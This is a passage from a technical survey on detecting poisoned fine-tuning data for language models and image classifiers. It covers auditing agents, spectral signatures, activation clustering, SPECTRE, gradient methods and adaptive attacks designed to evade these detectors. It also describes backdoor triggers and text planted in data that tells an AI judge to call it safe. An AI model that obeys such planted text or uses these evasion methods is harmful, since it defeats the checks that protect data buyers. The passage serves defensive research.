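Reading the whole batch in pieces avoids this problem, but the pattern would seldom be visible within a single piece. In the batch with 250 poisoned examples, a random piece of 100 examples would contain at most one poisoned example about 90% of the time. Sorting the batch by topic or annotator before splitting it should help, since related examples would then be in the same piece.

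### An agent that questions the trained model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an auditor for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It receives the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and gives one risk score from 0 to 10 for the whole job. It does not score single examples. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, which could use these tools in any order:

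- a viewer that returns one training example at a time;
- a summariser, in which a smaller model reads all the data 100 examples at a time, quotes suspicious examples, and a second pass condenses the results;
- questions put to both models, so that the auditor can compare their answers;
- a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, which measures how often a model complies;
- a version of the benchmark that the auditor can adapt, for example by adding a suspected trigger to every request;
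- a Python interpreter.

Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight attacks and five benign fine-tuning jobs, in more than 1,400 audits. The attacks covered six types: jailbreaks tied to a system prompt, harmful exchanges written in cipher, an ordinary dataset with 1% attack data mixed in, insecure code, insecure code behind a trigger, and number lists written by a misaligned model. The auditor examined each job 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs per set.

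The table gives the detection rate at two false positive rates. AUROC, in the last column, is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of an attack scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a benign job. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Tools | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
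| Benchmark only | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Data viewer only | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Viewer and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Viewer, questions, benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Viewer, questions, summariser | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Viewer, questions, adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Viewer, questions, adapted benchmark, summariser | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same with Python | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

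Access to the data helped most, because an auditor without it does not know what to ask the model. Several of the attacked models refused ordinary harmful requests and complied only when the request came with the right system prompt, cipher or trigger. In one audit, the agent noticed a marker string in the data and added it to harmful requests, and the safeguards failed. The agent also learned both ciphers from a few examples and used them to question the models.

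The summariser exposed the attack data that made up 1% of the set. A typical audit with the viewer and questions lasted about 20 turns, so the agent could view at most about 20 examples. A random sample of 20 from that set would contain no attack data 82% of the time. A buyer with a large batch and a small share of poisoned examples would need the summariser even more.

The headline result, 56.2% detection at 1% false positives, is fragile. It uses a threshold of 9, which 90 of the 160 attack audits and one of the 100 benign audits reached. Raising the threshold to 10 removes the false alarm but cuts detection to 6.2%. The last two rows of the table also show how much depends on a few benign audits. Detection at 1% false positives is 4.2% without Python and 56.2% with it, but at 5% false positives Python adds less than one percentage point, and the AUROC does not change. Python did help with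 ciphers, but a few very high scores for benign jobs probably explain most of the jump.

Four of the five benign jobs account for the false alarms that Egler and colleagues describe:

- The auditor took a set of questions about proteins and disease for false medical information.
- It gave high scores to insecure code written for teaching, although this data does not make a model misbehave more widely.
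- A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were of little use.
- After training on Alpaca, a model listed ways to destroy property when the auditor asked in a simple letter code. The original model had decoded the request and refused.

Some of these alarms were partly justified, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. A buyer would want to know that, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the data. Newer models are far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 and would probably catch more attacks. They may not raise fewer false alarms, though, because a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model, as Egler and colleagues point out.

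Repeating the audit reduced noise. In one version, another agent read the reports of ten audits, did its own investigation and gave the final score. With only the viewer and questions, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. Changing the model mattered less. With the same tools, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at 1% false positives, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet.

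A single audit with the viewer and questions cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. A data buyer would therefore spend most of the money on the trial run (training a throwaway model on the batch), which all but the data tools require. Some clean batches would also be flagged. If one batch in 100 were poisoned, a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1% would mean that 36% of the flagged batches were poisoned. After an alarm, the buyer would still have to find the examples responsible, although the agent's report often describes a pattern to search for.

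### Harmless poison, harmful clean data and text that addresses the judge

Clean-label poison contains nothing visibly wrong, so using a stronger model to read the batch does not necessarily help. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) tested five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on training data that weakens a model's refusals without containing harmful text. On three older datasets of this kind, the judges flagged between 62% and 100% of the examples. GPT-5-mini caught 64% of one set and GPT-5.5 caught all of it, so a better judge helps when the text contains some trace of intent. On a newer set of harmless preference pairs, four of the judges flagged nothing and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 8%. The comparison includes no ordinary data, so it doesn't show how many clean examples the judges would have flagged.

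A theme reader may detect a pattern across such examples, but the buyer may have requested that pattern. Those preference pairs resemble legitimate data for teaching a model not to refuse harmless requests, and a reader can only tell whether they belong by checking them against the labelling instructions. Some poison also gets past judges told exactly what to look for, as a later section explains.

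Clean data can cause false alarms when it contains harmful text on purpose. Safety training needs dangerous requests for the model to refuse, and a preference pair may include a harmful response as the rejected option. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public dataset that Egler and colleagues used as benign data. When they mixed 1% attack data into HelpSteer examples, the tool flagged ordinary examples but none of the attack data.

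The judge therefore needs separate instructions for each type of data. For refusal training, the buyer can tell it to check whether the response refuses properly and to ignore how alarming the request is. For a preference pair, the buyer should give it both responses with their labels and ask whether the choice follows the labelling instructions. Harmful content is normal in a rejected response but is a reason to look closer if it appears in the chosen one.

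Finally, text in the batch can include statements aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the data is safe and that any sign to the contrary should be ignored. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they expect that a skilled attacker might succeed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* presents each example as a data record in a separate message and instructs the judge to treat all of it as untrusted, including anything that looks like a system message or an instruction about the verdict.

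Scoring each example in a fresh conversation limits the damage further, because an instruction that the model follows can then change only one verdict. An agent is more exposed because one example can influence how it judges the whole batch, and because the agent can also run code. Its interpreter should have no access to other systems. A separate judge can also search the batch for text that addresses a reviewer. Such text has little reason to appear in most training data, so finding it would be a reason to examine the examples around it.

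## Spectral signatures and activation clustering in image classifiers

When the text doesn't reveal which examples are poisoned, a buyer can still train a trial model on the batch and examine how it represents each example. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes from an input. Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, use these lists to detect poison. Researchers built both for image classifiers and still use them as baselines for newer detectors.

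Both methods rely on the fact that a backdoored classifier gives one label to two groups of images for different reasons. It labels a bird "bird" because of how birds look, and a plane with one grey pixel "bird" because of the pixel. Since the pixel alone determines the label, training strengthens the network's response to it, which should separate the poisoned images from the clean ones in the network's representations.

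### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take one class at a time and collect the representation $h_i$ of every image with that label, from a layer near the end of the network.
3. Subtract the class average $\bar h$ from each representation.
4. Find the top singular vector $v$ of the matrix that has these centred representations as its rows.
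5. Give each image the score $s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove the highest-scoring images and retrain from scratch. If at most a fraction ε of the class could be poisoned, remove the top 1.5ε.

Each representation is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the images of one class form a cloud of points. The top singular vector $v$ is the direction in which that cloud is most stretched. A small group of points far off to one side stretches the cloud in its direction, so $v$ points towards the group. The score measures how far each image lies from the class average along $v$, so the far-off group scores highest.

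Tran and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes of 5,000. Each trigger was a coloured pixel or a small X or L. They took images from one class, added the trigger, labelled them as another class and put 250 or 500 of them into the training set. Over 16 runs, the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9%. After removal and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of that of a network trained without poisoned images.

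With 500 poisoned images, the procedure missed at most seven. With 250, it missed none in four of the eight runs and 57 in the worst one. The backdoor no longer worked with only those 57 images left, but it had already been the weakest of the 16. In fine-tuning data, 57 poisoned examples can be enough for a simple backdoor, such as the German one that Souly and colleagues planted.

The top singular value of the representations measures how spread out the cloud is along $v$. It rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when planes labelled as birds joined the real birds, and from 1,017 to 1,884 when cars labelled as cats joined the real cats. The second singular value rose much less, from 1,116 to 1,207 in the first case and from 892 to 1,031 in the second, so the poison stretched each cloud mainly in one direction. Tran and colleagues found no usable signal when they applied the same procedure to the pixels,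 which is why the method needs a trained network.

The procedure removes many clean images. As written, it removes images from every class, because the buyer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a bound of 250 poisoned images per class, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned images, only 6.7% of the removed images are poisoned.

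### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the procedure works. Let $\mu_C$ and $\mu_P$ be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images in a class, let ε be the poisoned share of that class, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The top direction then separates the groups if

$$\|\mu_P - \mu_C\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

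"Separates" means that some cut-off on the projection has fewer than a fraction ε of the clean images above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned images below it. Taking the square root gives the distance needed between the two averages, which is $\sqrt{6/0.05}\,\sigma$, or about 11σ, if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 35σ if 0.5% is.

Smaller shares need larger distances because of how the poison adds to the spread of the class. Along the line between the two averages, the variance of the mixture is the ordinary variance within the groups plus an extra term:

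$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\|\mu_P - \mu_C\|^2$$

For averages 11σ apart, this term is about 5.7σ² when the poisoned share is 5%. The clean images' variance is at most σ² in any direction, so the poison determines the top direction. At a share of 0.5% and the same distance, the term is only 0.6σ². If the clean images vary little along the line between the averages and a lot along some other line, they determine the top direction, and the scores depend little on the poison.

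The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for data of any shape, so the condition is much stricter than well-behaved data requires. The bird and cat measurements suggest that less separation can be enough. Adding the poison moved the class average by 6.2 units for the birds and 7.3 for the cats. If each case involved 500 poisoned images, the clean and poisoned averages were about 4σ apart for the birds and 5.6σ for the cats, taking σ from the clean images. The condition would have required about 8σ, yet Tran and colleagues saw a clear gap between the scores of clean and poisoned images. A buyer can't use the formula to rule out detection when the poisoned share is small, but can use it to see how quickly detection gets harder as that share shrinks.

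### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) divides the images in each class into two groups instead of ranking them. The method records the activations (the outputs of the network's units) in the last hidden layer and groups them by label. Independent component analysis then reduces each image's activations to ten numbers that are as statistically independent as possible, and k-means uses these numbers to sort each class into two clusters.

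Since k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, the buyer has to decide what they mean. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Relative size.** A poisoned class should split into a small poisoned cluster and a large clean one, while a clean class should split roughly in half.
- **Silhouette score.** For each image, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to the members of the other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over the class. A high average means that the class really does consist of two groups.
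- **Retraining.** Train a new model without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify that cluster. Divide the number of images that get their own label by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below 1 points to poison, because a model that never learned the trigger will label a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign.

Retraining worked best. Across ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The silhouette scores overlapped, since clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and two of the poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10. The other eight poisoned classes scored 0.13 to 0.33. Cluster size could also mislead, since a traffic-sign class with 30% poison split 29 to 71 and a clean digit class split 30 to 70. But retraining requires a second training run, and it should fail on clean-label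 poison, because a model that never saw those images would still predict the labels they carry, and the cluster would pass as clean.

With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, activation clustering put 99.97% of the images in the right group, compared with 59% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It also worked well when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. They expected this, because a network has to learn the difference between a stop sign and a speed limit sign but does not need to learn differences within a class. None of these tests used less than 10% poison, however, and on the traffic signs 10% was not enough to install the backdoor.

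In one small test on text, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews, labelled them as negative and trained a classifier with 10% poison in the negative class. Clustering separated all 479 poisoned reviews from the 4,798 clean ones. They then listed each cluster's main topics, which included words such as "bad" and "dull" for the large cluster and "good", "fun" and the signature for the small one. Such a list would help a buyer decide whether to read a cluster more closely. However, the test is weak evidence that clustering would catch harder triggers, because counting words would have found this signature without any training.

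### What the methods take for granted

Class labels help detection more than is obvious from the procedures. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are only 0.5% of the training set but nearly 5% of the one class they join, so sorting by label raises the poison share about tenfold before any statistical analysis. A fine-tuning batch of 50,000 examples with 250 poisoned ones has the same overall share but no classes. If the buyer treats it as one group, the sufficient distance is about 35σ instead of 11σ.

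Even with class labels, the buyer doesn't know which class to search. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, retested both methods on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays. In one X-ray run with 5% poison, the spectral scores had an AUROC of 0.94, but flagging as many images as were poisoned caught only 31% of the poisoned ones. This is apparently because the ranking takes the top 5% of each class. That was about 72 images from the poisoned class, which contained 235 poisoned images.

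The methods also need most of each class to be clean. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, with all the poison in one class, where it made up 9%, 33% and 50% of the images. As the share rose, the AUROC of the spectral scores fell from 0.93 to 0.81 and then to 0.55, barely better than guessing. Activation clustering caught 92% and 96% of the poisoned images at the two lower shares but none at the highest, where the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

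The clustering probably failed because Tamang's version ignores any cluster that holds more than 35% of its class, to avoid false alarms. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but the position of the class average may be the reason. When half of a class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned examples, so both groups are equally far from it and get similar scores. Poison is unlikely to make up half of a whole fine-tuning batch, but it could make up half of a small category, such as questions about one company.

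Activation clustering can raise false alarms on clean data even with the 35% rule. In two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images. It flagged nothing in the other three runs or in any run on clean X-rays. The CIFAR-10 runs differed only in their random seed, so a buyer who gets an alarm should repeat the trial run with a new seed before acting on the alarm.

The spectral signatures method requires an upper bound on the share of poisoned images, which the buyer can only guess. If a class contains 250 poisoned images and the buyer allows for 50, the method removes 75 images and leaves at least 175 poisoned ones. If the buyer allows for 1,000, it removes 1,500 images from that class alone, at least 1,250 of them clean.

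Both methods rely on the assumption that the poisoned images share one cause, which would place them along one direction or in one cluster. An attacker who uses several triggers breaks this assumption.

### SPECTRE

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed that small shares of poisoned images and multiple triggers easily defeat the 2018 methods, and they proposed a fix. They poisoned the deer class of CIFAR-10 with pictures of trucks in which they had changed one pixel. In some runs, they changed the same pixel in every poisoned image. In others, they divided the images among three different pixels and used all three at test time. The table gives the attack success rate after they removed the images each method flagged and retrained the network.

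| Triggers | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |

Spectral signatures succeeded only against a single trigger with 500 poisoned images. With 125, they made the backdoor stronger, because they removed clean images and so raised the share of poisoned ones. The results for 250 poisoned images with one trigger are far worse than those of Tran and colleagues, who used the same data set and number of poisoned images. The networks and triggers differed in detail, so success at this share seems to depend on the particular attack. The clustering column is a less direct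 comparison, because Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster was poisoned but removed only a random part of it.

Their diagnosis is that the poison often lies in a direction in which clean images hardly vary. The poisoned images then stand out clearly along that direction, but the class as a whole is more stretched along others, and the top singular vector misses them. SPECTRE solves this by whitening the data, which means rescaling the space so that clean images vary equally in every direction:

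$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu)$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean images. The covariance describes how much the images vary in each direction. Any unevenness in the spread that remains after whitening should come from the poison.

The buyer has only the mixture of clean and poisoned images, so the poisoned ones would skew an ordinary estimate of the clean images' statistics. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which a small fraction of arbitrary points can barely shift. In the test with one trigger and 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE detected none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

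The number of examples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the number of dimensions, but the representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only about 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first keeps only the $k$ directions with the most variation. No fixed $k$ worked for every attack, so the method tries values up to 100 and keeps the one that makes the suspects stand out most.

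The last change is to the score. Poison from one strong trigger may lie along a single direction, while poison from several triggers may spread over many. SPECTRE uses a score that covers both cases:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\Big(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\Big)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data and $I$ is the identity matrix. With α = 0, the score is the squared distance from the centre divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction, which the original method uses. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In a test with two triggers and 250 poisoned images, that setting left 30 poisoned images in the data, compared with 69 when scoring by distance alone and 97 when scoring by the top direction alone.

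SPECTRE also identifies the poisoned class by picking the one with the highest average score after whitening. It chose correctly for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. Filtering only that class avoids most of the loss of clean data. With 250 poisoned images and a correct bound on their number, SPECTRE removes 375 images from the class, up to two thirds of them poisoned. False positives are then about 0.25% of the whole set, which is low enough to be useful at this poison share.

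SPECTRE also worked on clean-label poison, where the poisoned images look correctly labelled. In one such attack, both methods caught all the poisoned images when there were 250, but when there were 125, spectral signatures caught only one while SPECTRE still caught them all. To use SPECTRE, the buyer still needs class labels, a majority of clean examples and a bound on the share of poisoned examples. Whitening can only magnify an existing difference between the representations of clean and poisoned examples.

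### When poisoned and clean images do not separate

Some attacks leave little difference for the detector to find. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) made poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. They tested spectral signatures on ten pairs of classes, with 100 poisoned and 800 clean images in each target class, and specified the target class for the detector. It flagged 135 images per pair. In eight pairs, none of the flagged images were poisoned. The other two pairs had 8 and 55 poisoned images among those flagged. Picking 135 images at random would have caught 15 per pair on average.

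These results probably overstate the method's weakness. In their main experiments, Saha and colleagues started from a network trained on clean images and retrained only its last layer. The earlier layers never learned from the poison, so they could not amplify a signal from it. But spectral signatures did similarly poorly against a newer clean-label attack, *Checkerboard* (2026), catching none of the poison on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 15%.

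The broadest challenge came from *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). Latent separability means that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's representations. Qi and colleagues first confirmed this for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images. They then designed two attacks to make the groups overlap. Without a defence, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 97.5%.

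The table gives the detection rates, and its last column shows how much of an unpoisoned training set each method removed. The methods include SCAn, which dates from 2021 and tests whether a class contains two groups.

| Method | Six existing attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch | Removed from a clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
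| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

SPECTRE caught nearly all the poison from the existing attacks but almost none from the new ones, which still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time after SPECTRE cleaned the data. Activation clustering was weak even against the existing attacks at this poisoning rate, catching all the poison from one, about a third from three and none from two.

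The detectors began to work again when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000, because the network then inevitably learned a strong response to the trigger. Even with 150 poisoned images, the overlap was incomplete, since a boundary drawn using labels for which images were poisoned showed some difference between the groups. A better detector might therefore find this difference, but a buyer would have to look for it without those labels.

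These attacks are also unreliable. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, compared ten attacks on four image data sets. With 0.3% of the data poisoned (150 images in CIFAR-10), Adaptive-Patch succeeded 92% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% of the time on each of the other data sets. Adaptive-Blend did better, with success rates from 54% to 88%. Evading detection means little unless the attack also worked because, as Tajalli and colleagues warn, a failed backdoor also looks well hidden. A network that has not learned the trigger would not be expected to represent the poisoned images differently.

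For a buyer, the main lesson of the adaptive attacks is that a clean result from these detectors is not evidence of a clean batch. A flagged group may also be harmless, since natural features can look just like backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of ordinary features that act as triggers although nobody planted them. Adding antlers to a picture makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to call it a deer, and a tennis ball has a similar effect in ImageNet, a larger photo dataset.

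Khaddaj and colleagues propose replacing separability with the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such image. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to flag the planted one first. Their method worked on a range of standard image backdoors. In a fine-tuning batch, however, the strongest feature could easily be something the buyer ordered, such as a fixed answer format.

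## Clustering representations and gradients of language-model data

A fine-tuning batch has no class labels. Before applying spectral signatures or activation clustering to it, a buyer has to choose which examples to compare and which vector will represent each one. Two newer methods built for language models, GraCeFul and GradSentry, use gradients instead of representations and require the buyer to make fewer choices.

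### Grouping examples without classes

The simplest choice is to treat the whole batch as one group. Suppose a batch of 50,000 examples contains 48,000 ordinary questions, 1,500 requests for SQL (a database query language), 250 requests for poems and 250 poisoned examples. Suppose also that each of the three small groups lies 10σ from the ordinary questions in a different direction, where σ is the spread within a group.

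As with a poisoned class of images, a group that makes up a fraction ε of the batch adds ε(1−ε) times its squared distance to the variance along its direction. The SQL requests add about 2.9σ², while the poems and the poison add only 0.5σ² each, so the top singular vector points towards the SQL. If the buyer removes the 375 highest-scoring examples, nearly all will be harmless SQL requests. The poison would have to lie more than 24σ away to determine the top direction. Activation clustering would probably also flag the SQL requests, because k-means would split them off as a small, tight cluster, which the method treats as a sign of poisoning.

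In a real batch, the language, format and topic of the text are likely to produce the strongest directions, because they affect nearly every token, while a trigger may affect only a few.

Grouping the examples by task would separate out the SQL requests. Among the remaining examples, the poems would stand out just as much as the poison, and a reviewer would have to read both clusters to tell them apart.

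Whether grouping by topic helps depends on the trigger. If all 250 poisoned examples concern one company and the batch has 1,000 questions about that company, grouping those questions together raises the poisoned share from 0.5% to 25%. If the trigger is a phrase scattered across all topics, splitting the batch into 50 groups of 1,000 leaves about five poisoned examples in each group, which is still 0.5% and too few to form a clear cluster.

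The closest substitute for a class label is what the response does, such as refusing. If 250 of 5,000 refusals are poisoned, the poisoned share is 5%, about the same as in a poisoned CIFAR-10 class. But the buyer has to guess which behaviour to group by, as when testing words for links to a label. Trying more groupings makes it more likely that one is right, but also produces more false alarms.

### Choosing what to represent

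A reference model that has not been trained on the delivered data mostly represents a text's topic and style. Representation methods therefore usually need a trial fine-tuning run on that data, so that the model can learn to respond to any trigger in it.

How clearly poisoned examples separate from clean ones also depends on the layer. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues) plotted the representations of film reviews in a backdoored BERT model. The poisoned and clean reviews were mixed together in the first layer but formed separate groups in the fifth.

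The choice of token position also matters. In most large language models, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. A vector from the last token of the prompt therefore contains nothing about the response in the data, though after a trial run it may reflect the response the model is about to give. A vector from the end of the response can reflect both the prompt and the response, but a long response may obscure a short trigger. Averaging over all tokens has a similar drawback.

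Prompt vectors are useful when the trigger makes poisoned prompts similar, and response vectors when the planted behaviour makes the responses similar. If the trigger is a topic, prompt vectors will group the examples on that topic whether or not they are poisoned. Joining the two vectors could reveal an odd combination of prompt and response, but it also adds dimensions in which harmless examples can differ. The experiments described below mostly vary the model and the layer, so a buyer can learn little from them about whether to use prompt vectors, response vectors or both.

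### Text classifiers

Text classifiers are the closest language equivalent of image classifiers because their data still has classes. Hu and colleagues built a detector for a user who has a small clean sample and a finished classifier that may contain a backdoor. It whitens the representations, as SPECTRE does, and measures how far each text lies from the clean average, using only the three layers that best separate groups in the clean sample. A second score measures whether the representation changes mainly in one direction from layer to layer. The detector flags a text if the weighted sum of the two scores exceeds a threshold that about 5% of clean texts would exceed.

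Across four attacks, four models and three data sets, the detector caught an average of 93.7% of the poisoned texts, with an average false positive rate of 5.9%. Triggers in natural language were harder to catch in some models. With BERT on film reviews, the detector caught all the texts with rare words but only 68% of those rewritten in a biblical style and 56% of those with a fixed sentence structure. With Qwen-2.5, a newer model with 3 billion parameters, it caught 99.8% of the texts in a biblical style and 87% of those with a fixed sentence structure. Choosing which layers to use seems to matter, because an older method that measures distance in every layer caught only about 23% of the poisoned film reviews on average.

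A buyer would probably get worse results. The models were trained on data that was 20% poisoned, which should make them respond strongly to the trigger, and the method needs clean data to set its averages and thresholds. Even with the same error rates, if 0.5% of a batch were poisoned, only about 7% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

### Code models

Models that describe code are closer to a buyer's situation, because they output text and have no fixed classes. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on models that summarize a Python function in one sentence or predict its name. They compared three triggers: a fixed piece of dead code (code that never runs), dead code that varied from example to example, and an "adaptive" trigger that renamed the variables differently in each function.

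The table shows results for spectral signatures with 5% poison, averaged over runs that used one, two or three top directions. The false positive rates depend on the detector flagging exactly as many examples as were poisoned, a number a buyer would not know.

| Trigger | Summaries: detection | False positives | Names: detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 94.7% | 0.3% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
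| Varied dead code | 95.0% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.3% |
| Renamed variables | 1.4% | 5.2% | 29.8% | 3.7% |

In the summary task, the detector caught fewer of the examples with renamed variables than random selection would have. When a smaller share of the data was poisoned, it missed even some of the cruder triggers. At 0.5%, it caught 89% of the examples with fixed dead code in the summary task and 46% in the naming task, but none of those with varied dead code in either task.

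Activation clustering failed on all three triggers. With 5% of the data poisoned, the smaller cluster contained between 36% and 48% of all examples. At most 12% of that cluster was poisoned, and in one case none of it was. Discarding the cluster would have removed at least a third of the clean data.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, asked whether better settings would help. They used the summary task and the same three kinds of trigger, at poison shares of 1%, 5% and 10%. For each of the nine attacks they tried 28 settings, which varied three things:

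- **The number of top directions used for the score**, from 1 to 50. With 1% poison, the backdoor still worked 98% of the time on average after filtering with up to three directions, but only 11% of the time with ten or more. At the higher shares, fewer directions did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error.
- **The model that supplied the representations.** CodeBERT did better on dead code and CodeT5 on renamed variables, again with wide margins of error.
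- **The fraction of the data removed.** Removing 15% left an average attack success rate of 67%, compared with 78% after removing 10%.

The result for 1% poison is consistent with the SQL example, because a small poisoned group may still appear in the tenth or twentieth strongest direction. However, removing 10% of a set with 1% poison also discards many clean examples. The false positive rate is at least 9%, and at most a tenth of the removed examples can be poisoned.

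When 5% of the data was poisoned, the best settings that removed 15% of the data caught 94% to 97% of the poison, a range calculated from how much of the remaining data was clean. They also wrongly removed about 11% of the clean examples. The poison included examples with renamed variables, which Yang and colleagues had found almost impossible to detect.

The two groups disagree about which trigger is the most dangerous. In the CodeBERT test by Yang and colleagues, filtering cut the success rate of fixed dead code from 100% to 8% but left that of renamed variables at 96%. Using the usual ten directions, Le and colleagues found that fixed dead code still worked 98% of the time after filtering and renamed variables never did. The two groups measured success after filtering differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a buyer can't assume that a published detection rate will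 hold in another setting.

A buyer also cannot choose the best setting as Le and colleagues did, by training a model after each filtering run and testing it with the known trigger. They repeated part of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer code model, with 1% poison. Using 50 directions instead of 10 halved the success rate of attacks that used renamed variables, from 25% to 12.5%, and of those that used varied dead code, from 100% to 50%. Attacks that used fixed dead code still succeeded every time. Such round percentages suggest that the results rest on very few test cases.

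The errors also show that the poisoning signal is mixed with ordinary properties of the data, such as length. When Le and colleagues used CodeBERT's representations, the poisoned functions the detector missed were longer on average than those it caught, but with CodeT5's they were shorter. The data consisted entirely of Python functions with one-sentence summaries, and a typical fine-tuning batch is much more varied.

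In both groups' experiments, every poisoned function in the summary task had the same summary, about loading data safely from the disk. Yang and colleagues took their representations from the part of the model that processes the code, so their detector did not use the summary. Counting repeated summaries would have caught even the functions with renamed variables, at least when thousands of functions shared one sentence. A buyer whose detector uses only representations of the prompt can miss poison that is obvious in the response.

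### GraCeFul

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) begins by testing an existing method, CUBE, on models that generate text. CUBE trains the model on the suspect data for one pass, then clusters the last hidden state of each example. With Llama-2-7B, on four question-answering datasets with 10% poison, CUBE caught every poisoned example, but the reported scores imply that it also discarded 10% to 66% of the clean ones.

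Their own method, GraCeFul, uses gradients. The gradient of an example is the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that example. It depends on both the prompt and the response, and the buyer can compute it without training the model on the batch. GraCeFul works as follows:

1. Take one example at a time and compute the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's last hidden vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The gradient is a matrix with one row per token and one column per hidden dimension, which in Llama-2-7B means 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns.
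2. Apply a two-dimensional cosine transform. This rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves, from slow ones that stretch across the whole matrix to fast ones that change from one entry to the next. JPEG compression does the same with small blocks of an image.
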